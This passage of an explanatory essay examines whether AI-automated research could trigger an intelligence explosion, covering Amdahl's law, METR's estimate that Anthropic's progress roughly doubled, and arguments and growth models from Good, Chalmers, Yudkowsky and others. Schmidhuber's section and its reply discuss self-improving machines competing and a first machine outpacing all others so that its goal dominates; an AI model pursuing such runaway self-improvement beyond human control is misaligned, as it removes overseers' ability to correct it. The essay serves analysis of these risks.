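overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

With p = 0.5 and s = 10, the overall speedup is 1/0.55, or about 1.8. With p = 0.9, the same tenfold gain makes the whole about 5.3 times faster. The overall speedup therefore depends mostly on how much of the work the models don't speed up. In the ten-week project, that work grows from half the total time to 91% of it. OpenAI similarly expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more of its researchers' effort and become the main bottlenecks.

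Anthropic has already met one such bottleneck. Claude produces so much code that human review now delays the work. Anthropic's staff also have far more new ideas and tools than they can pursue. Claude can take over some of the reviewing, and an automated Claude reviewer now checks proposed changes before anyone merges them. Anthropic found that this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai.

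Favaro and Clark argue that progress will keep accelerating even if Claude never learns to choose good research directions. They reason that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, and that choosing directions is a single-digit percentage of the work. If that share is 5%, Amdahl's law would allow a speed-up of up to 20 times before people's decisions became the limit. But the other 95% includes running experiments, which takes computing time as well as programming. Even if a model writes the code for an experiment in a minute, the result may still take a week. Faster coding then helps only if researchers use it to choose better experiments or make each one use less computing time.

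The law assumes that the laboratory keeps doing the same work in the same proportions. When code is easy to produce, researchers can try things that used to be too much trouble, and some of these attempts may prove useful. The formula leaves out that benefit, so it gives only a rough estimate of the pace of research and can't replace measuring it.

### Is the pace itself rising?

Anthropic's public estimates of how much AI speeds up its research have been more cautious than its figures for the share of work AI does. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the company wrote in its August 2026 Risk Report that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. In the document that accompanied Claude Opus 5.5 in September, it put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

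The first detailed outside estimate came on 5 November, in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Staff at METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI models, spent eleven weeks on it, using internal data and about fifteen interviews. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them.

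The main public evidence is an index that combines a model's scores on many benchmarks into one number. Since October 2025, the index for Anthropic's models has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The calculation includes several models that Anthropic has not released. As thezvi observes, based on the public models alone, one could argue that the pace had hardly changed, apart from one jump with Mythos.

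The size of the increase depends on how it is measured. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable choices in the analysis gave increases of 1.1 to 2.9 times, and that including every developer's models gave 1.4. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds METR's own reservations that the index favours tasks that are easy to check and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. A slow baseline could raise the ratio a good deal. For example, if the index used to rise by 10 points a year and now rises by 19, the ratio is 1.9, but against a more typical pace of 13 points it would be about 1.5.

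METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses, with a lot of uncertainty, that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, and thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025. If the pace has doubled and AI is responsible for 80% of the increase, AI alone would have made it about 1.8 times as fast. METR's estimate of a doubling is therefore compatible with Anthropic's statement that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the confidential version of the August report was even closer to METR's estimate, with a central figure just below two and the possibility that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators.

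Employees' own estimates are far higher. In informal Slack polls, staff who used the most capable internal model estimated that AI made them around 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR considers these polls very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and one person's gain is not the company's. Bottlenecks could explain much of the gap. By Amdahl's law, making 55% of the work 12 times faster would double overall speed.

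If METR is right, Anthropic has some evidence that better versions make later improvements come faster, which the Darwin Gödel Machine lacked. But people are still part of every cycle. Staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting them, although METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more. METR also saw no major bottleneck that would stop further progress in the next twelve months. However, its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment, and it has little confidence in its latest view.

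Outsiders cannot check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepts that this makes the work harder to verify. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argues that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up would show other companies how to go faster too. He also promises a report with Anthropic's own analysis.

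On the same day, METR published a second assessment, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed with Anthropic that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought those models might already have crossed the threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning.

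## From self-improving programs to an intelligence explosion

In an intelligence explosion, each improvement would bring the next one sooner, until the newest systems were far more capable than people. If Anthropic's research does move about twice as fast as it used to, that is a large gain for one company but not yet an intelligence explosion. The argument that such an explosion could happen is older than any self-improving program.

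### Good's argument and Chalmers's version

Good's argument of 1965 has four steps:

1. An ultraintelligent machine would far surpass any person in every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion.

If such a machine existed, the first three steps would be hard to fault. The fourth needs more support than Good gave it. It relies on the unstated assumption that the process can repeat, as Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. The size of the later improvements matters too. Suppose the first machine scores 100 on some scale of ability, its successor 110, the next one 115 and the one after that 117.5. Every machine designs a better one, but none reaches 120 because each gain is half the previous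 one.

Chalmers tried to make the argument more explicit in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010). He used "AI" for a machine of at least human intelligence, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any person, and "AI++" for one as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. He argued that there will be AI before long, AI+ soon after, and AI++ soon after that, where "before long" could mean centuries and "soon after" could mean decades. Each premise has the condition "absent defeaters", which allows for wars, disasters and a decision not to build such machines.

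Chalmers based the step from AI+ to AI++ on what he called the proportionality thesis, which holds that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each system is 10% more intelligent than its designer, the fiftieth successor is about 117 times as intelligent as the first system.

Chalmers defended the thesis by observing that fairly small differences in people's ability can have an enormous effect on what they design. Alan Turing, for example, helped invent the computer, while most people invent nothing comparable. This is some evidence that design ability depends strongly on intelligence within the human range. It is weaker evidence about a long series of machines, because later improvements may be harder to find than earlier ones. Ord discusses a more basic problem, which is that nobody has an agreed scale of intelligence,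 so it isn't clear what 10% more of it would be.

### Schmidhuber's reply

Schmidhuber replied to Chalmers in *Philosophers & Futurists, Catch Up!* (2012), arguing that work on self-improving machines was much further along than philosophers realised, with concrete designs going back to his own 1987 thesis. One of these designs, the Gödel machine, changes its values only if the change is better according to its current values.

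He wrote that attempts to ensure that all AIs are provably friendly "seem doomed", because once somebody posts a practical recipe for a self-improving machine, many people will give such machines many different goals. The machines would then compete. The laws of physics and the supply of resources would determine which goals helped a machine to multiply, and the survivors would define what counts as moral.

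Schmidhuber's point about the neglected designs is fair, but Chalmers's premises concern when machines will arrive, and a design can exist for decades before anyone gets it to work. The Gödel machine, for example, was still unfinished in 2013.

We also learn little about practical speed from proofs of optimality. The guarantee for Hutter's HSEARCH, for example, is asymptotic, so it is useful only for problems so large that the method's constant overhead hardly matters. If that overhead were a billion years, the guarantee would still hold, but the computer would produce nothing in anyone's lifetime. The Gödel machine's theorem is not asymptotic, but it puts no limit on how long the search for a proof takes.

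The prediction about safety assumes that somebody will publish the method and that many machines of similar power will compete. Developers who feared the result could keep the method secret, although secrets leak and a second group may find the same method. If self-improvement were very fast, the first machine to start might get so far ahead that it had no competitors, and its goal would matter more than all the others. The competition Schmidhuber assumes is more likely if self-improvement is slow. Even then, people would have reasons to care which machines survived, regardless of what the survivors called moral.

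### Room for improvement

An agent that already makes the best possible choices has nothing to gain from rewriting itself, so an intelligence explosion has to start from a system that is not yet optimal. This is an inference from the definitions, and neither Good nor Chalmers put it this way.

Sorting shows how quickly a program can run out of room for improvement. When a program sorts 1,000 numbers, switching from comparing every pair to splitting and merging the list cuts the comparisons about 56-fold, to at most 8,977. No comparison-based method can guarantee fewer than 8,530, so all later rewrites together can reduce that maximum by only 5%.

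An optimal agent could still become more powerful by buying computers, but only by following its existing program. The program itself can improve a great deal only if it is far from the best possible one. This matters for safety because the proofs that an optimal agent will keep its goal don't cover a system that far from optimal.

### Yudkowsky's case for fast growth

A wide gap makes large gains possible but doesn't make them fast. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky asked how much a system gains by using its improved abilities to improve itself further. He compared this to a nuclear chain reaction, in which each splitting atom causes on average k others to split. If each improvement leads to 0.9 further improvements of the same size, one improvement produces ten in total, counting itself, and the process stops. The total is a hundred when k is 0.99 and has no limit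 once k reaches 1.

Yudkowsky thought that k could well exceed 1, partly because of evidence from human evolution. Our brains are three to four times the size of a chimpanzee's, and natural selection produced the difference in a few million years, which is fast for evolution. Our abilities have grown far more than fourfold. If each gain in intelligence had been much harder to achieve than the last, or much less useful, evolution should have slowed down or stopped.

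He also argued that a self-improving machine would progress faster than the history of science suggests. Scientists have had to solve harder and harder problems with brains of the same design. A machine that redesigned its own mind would be better equipped for each new problem, and it could run much faster than a brain.

The evidence from evolution is indirect. Natural selection changes genes at random and keeps what works, so its pace need not match that of a programmer looking for the next design. People also owe many of their abilities to what earlier generations wrote down and taught them, so it is hard to tell how much of their difference from chimpanzees comes from the brain alone. Yudkowsky presented the size of the returns as an open problem, and researchers have since tried to measure it with models from economics.

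### A growth model

The standard model describes how quickly software improves once AI systems do all the research. In Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, it starts from this equation:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) · E^λ

A is the quality of AI software, which can be measured by how many automated researchers a fixed stock of computers can run. dA/dt is the speed at which A rises, and E is the amount of research labour. The exponent λ sets how much extra labour helps. Doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress if λ = 1, but less than doubles it if λ is smaller, because researchers get in one another's way. The exponent β sets how much harder new ideas become to find as the software improves.

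If AI systems do all the research, the amount of labour is proportional to the quality of the software, so E = kA for some constant k. Putting this into the equation gives

dA/dt = c · A^(1+λ−β)

where c is k^λ, a constant that sets the overall pace. Each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ, because there are more researchers, and divides it by 2^β, because ideas are harder to find. If λ is larger than β, each doubling takes less time than the last. If it is smaller, each takes longer.

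Suppose λ is 1 and the first doubling takes 12 months:

| Doubling | β = 0.8 | β = 1 | β = 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second | 10.4 | 12 | 14.3 |
| Third | 9.1 | 12 | 17.0 |
| Tenth | 3.4 | 12 | 57.1 |

In the first column, the doubling times shrink so quickly that infinitely many of them fit into less than eight years. Nobody expects this to happen literally, but it shows how much the outcome depends on a modest difference in β. In the last column, the software keeps improving without limit, but ever more slowly. AI systems do all the research in both cases, so full automation is not enough for an explosion.

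Economists combine the two exponents into r = λ/β, the return to research effort. Progress speeds up only if r is above 1. In the three columns, r is 1.25, 1 and 0.8.

### Are ideas getting too hard to find?

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) that diminishing returns make an intelligence explosion unlikely. He cites *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), in which the economist Nicholas Bloom and three colleagues measured research effort in several industries. Doubling the number of transistors on a chip every two years took about 18 times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971.

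That steep rise is still compatible with an explosion in the growth model. An 18-fold increase is a little over four doublings of effort, and the number of transistors doubled about 21 times in the same 43 years. Each doubling of effort therefore went with about five doublings of the number of transistors, which gives an r of about 5. Chan and colleagues caution that Bloom's measure includes spending on equipment, so the return to researchers alone would be lower. For the American economy as a whole, Bloom's figures imply an r of only about a third. Ideas became harder to find in both cases, and whether the model predicts an explosion depends on how much harder.

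Thorstad also observes that exponential growth in computing power has often brought only steady gains in performance. Chess programs, for instance, gain a roughly constant number of rating points each time their computing power doubles. Measured by the odds, though, this steady gain is exponential, because a 400-point lead means that the stronger player should score about ten times as much as the weaker one, and an 800-point lead means about a hundred times as much. His observation still counts against the assumption that ten times the computing power makes a system ten times as intelligent.

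*From Grind to Grasp* (2026) explains that progress can also speed up even as each improvement takes more work. If the next improvement takes twice as much work but researchers can now do three times as much work per month, it arrives in two-thirds of the time. Writing, printing and digital networks had this kind of effect by saving people from rediscovering what others already knew.

Thorstad's argument is most convincing as a reason to ask for evidence. An explosion requires r to stay above 1 over many doublings, and neither Good's argument nor Chalmers's proportionality thesis shows that it will.

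### Estimates of the returns

In 2025 Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson reviewed the evidence on software in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*. They concluded that if AI automates AI research, the feedback could overcome diminishing returns and speed up progress significantly. They answered the objection that training a new model takes too long by arguing that better algorithms have made training and experiments more efficient and could keep shortening them.

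Chan and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in September 2026. Eth and Davidson are among the co-authors, so this is not an independent check. The co-authors also include Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic, and the neural network pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

The main figures in their paper come from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who estimated r for three areas of AI research from historical data. Their central estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9, but the uncertainty is large. For two of the three areas, the 90% interval extends well below 1, in one case to 0.38.

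Averaging the central estimates gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so each doubling takes about 76% as long as the last. Chan and colleagues assume the first doubling takes 4.5 months, in line with recent progress in training efficiency. On these figures, software would be improving ten times as fast as it does today about a year and a half after full automation.

This calculation uses a surprisingly high value of λ. At that value, doubling the number of researchers makes progress about 2.6 times as fast, whereas Ord describes λ as at most 1 because researchers duplicate one another's work. Halving both exponents leaves r unchanged, but the tenfold speed-up then takes about 32 months instead of 17. The pace would therefore remain uncertain even if r were known exactly.

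Chan and colleagues list several reasons why r itself could be wrong:

- The estimates measure research labour by counting the people who published papers in a field, which may miss work in neighbouring fields.
- They use the computing power needed to train a model, while the number of automated researchers depends more directly on the computing power needed to run one.
- Computing power grew quickly over the same years, so some of the progress credited to better software may really have come from more hardware. This would make r look too high.
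- They mostly leave out improvements made after a model's main training, which would make r look too low.

The number of automated researchers could be large from the start. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's computers can generate about 10 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) a day, and that a day of research takes about 500,000 tokens. That would be enough for 20 million researchers, though the true figure could be ten times higher or lower. The estimate assumes that a system as good as a human expert needs no more computing power than today's models. It also assigns all the computing power to running the researchers, leaving none for their experiments.

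### Is the feedback strong enough now?

Full automation is still ahead, but today's models may already help enough to keep progress accelerating. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) look for "self-sustaining acceleration", in which AI progress speeds up without any growth in human labour or computing power.

One analysis measures ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score on many benchmarks. It estimates that making algorithms about 2.7 times as efficient adds 6.5 points to a model's score. It assumes that efficiency rises in proportion to research effort, since both have roughly tripled each year. For the self-improvement loop to sustain itself, those 6.5 points must therefore multiply research effort by at least 2.7, or raise it about 15% per point.

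The actual gain seems to have been smaller. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI made engineers faster at all. In 2026, engineers at Anthropic estimated that a newer model made them four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think this estimate is very likely too high, but even a fourfold gain over 16 points is only about 9% per point, whereas a gain of 15% per point would have raised productivity about ninefold.

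An average over 16 points could hide a recent change. If productivity had doubled over the first twelve points and doubled again over the last four, the recent gain would be about 19% per point, above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point has been rising.

The threshold is uncertain too. It would drop to about 10% if a doubling of research effort brought 1.5 doublings in efficiency, which is within the range that Chan and colleagues use for r. The two papers measure research effort differently, so their figures are not interchangeable, but a plausible change in one assumption would remove most of the gap. In a research note for METR (2026), two members of the team call the calculation "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

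Better data would narrow the range. Both papers recommend that AI companies disclose how they divide research spending between staff, experiments and running AI systems. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring these reports, because most of the relevant information exists only inside the companies.

### What could stop the acceleration early

Even a loop that is strong enough at first may weaken. Some parts of AI software are already close to their limits. Cunningham and colleagues point out that if the code that runs calculations on a chip is 50% efficient, it can only become twice as efficient. AI may also improve some parts of the process and not others. Progress would then come in a spurt that ends when the neglected parts take up most of the resources.

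In *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, Cunningham and Shetty (2026) compare an AI agent to a robot that helps people pick apples. A robot that can reach two metres will soon clear the lower branches. After that, more robots of the same height don't help, but a taller one would. Similarly, agents that find hundreds of small improvements to an algorithm may have little effect on later progress unless they also become able to find harder ones.

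Experiments need computing power as well as researchers. If experiments must grow in proportion to the largest models to test ideas properly, the limited data suggest that better software alone cannot produce an intelligence explosion. Researchers can often predict the behaviour of large models from much smaller ones, which eases the problem, but some methods work well only at large scale. Chan and colleagues describe the evidence as mixed.

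If software alone is not enough for an intelligence explosion, money may help. Better models bring in more revenue, which pays for more chips and data to help produce even better models. This loop is slower because factories and data centres take years to build, and it ultimately depends on how much the rest of the economy can afford to invest.

An acceleration might also be narrow. Systems can practise and improve rapidly in AI research and mathematics because many results there are quick to check, while biology often requires slow physical experiments. Cunningham and colleagues therefore think progress will more likely accelerate first in fields where computers can check the answers. That could still change the world considerably, but it would fall short of Good's machine, which surpasses people at everything.

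### The time each generation takes

Ord thinks the usual equation makes one kind of explosion look too easy. It treats improvement as continuous, with each tiny gain helping immediately. In practice, an AI system has to finish building its successor before the successor can contribute, and a large training run can take three months or more. Ord calls the length of one such cycle the *generation time*.

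Suppose ability starts at 1 and each generation adds the square of its present ability. Ability then goes 1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806. If each generation takes three months, ability grows 1,806-fold in a year. This growth is faster than any exponential, but ability stays finite. In the continuous version of the rule, ability becomes infinite after three months, when the step-by-step version has only reached 2.

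Ord proves that ability can become infinite in a finite time only if the generation time shrinks towards zero quickly enough and the gains, added together, have no upper limit. He illustrates this with an old example by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff. Suppose computers double in speed every two years, and AI systems running on them take over designing the next ones. The first doubling takes two years, the second takes one, the third takes six months, and infinitely many doublings fit into four years. But if no generation can take less than three months, computer speed ends up doubling every three months.

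This result matters most for the definition Cunningham and colleagues use, in which ability becomes infinite in a finite time. Ord considers it highly unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. Chan and colleagues use a weaker definition, a burst of progress that compresses years of advances into months or less, which a minimum generation time doesn't rule out. In Solomonoff's example, computers that double in speed every three months become 16 times faster each year.

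### Ultimate limits

Every form of growth in these models must eventually stop because physical hardware has limits. In his convergence theory, Yampolskiy conjectures that self-improving systems with different starting designs would end up with much the same design, because each would approach the best one possible.

If Yampolskiy is right that self-improving programs all approach a single best design, an intelligence explosion has an upper limit, and the choice of starting program matters less than people think. But if that limit is far above human ability, an explosion could still happen. The conjecture also fits badly with his claim that every change to a program involves a trade-off, since there would then be no single best design. And a system that accepts only improvements might stop well short of the best design, at one that no small change improves.

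The theory of computation sets another kind of limit. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* proves that a program that computably rewrites itself, including the part that does the rewriting, can never solve a problem that no program with the same outside resources could solve. For example, it will never have a general method for deciding whether any given program eventually stops. But the proof ignores time and memory. A program that sorts a list in a second and one that takes a century count as equally capable, so the proof sets no limit on how fast or how far programs can improve in practice.

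The same paper has a more practical result about knowing when an improvement is complete. Suppose a program is learning a yes-or-no rule about whole numbers from a teacher, and the rule depends only on the last three binary digits. The program asks about 3, 5 and 6 (011, 101 and 110 in binary) and is told no, yes and yes. These answers fit both "the last two digits differ" and "the third digit from the right is 1", but the two rules disagree about the number 1. Because the program knows what kind of rule to expect, it can work out which further question would distinguish them. However, the paper proves that no general procedure can find a sufficient set of questions for every family of possible rules, even when there are only two candidates.

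This makes it harder to be certain that a new version has learned what it should. A system that accepts changes based on test results doesn't require that certainty, so it can keep improving quickly, but some of its successors may have learned the wrong rule.
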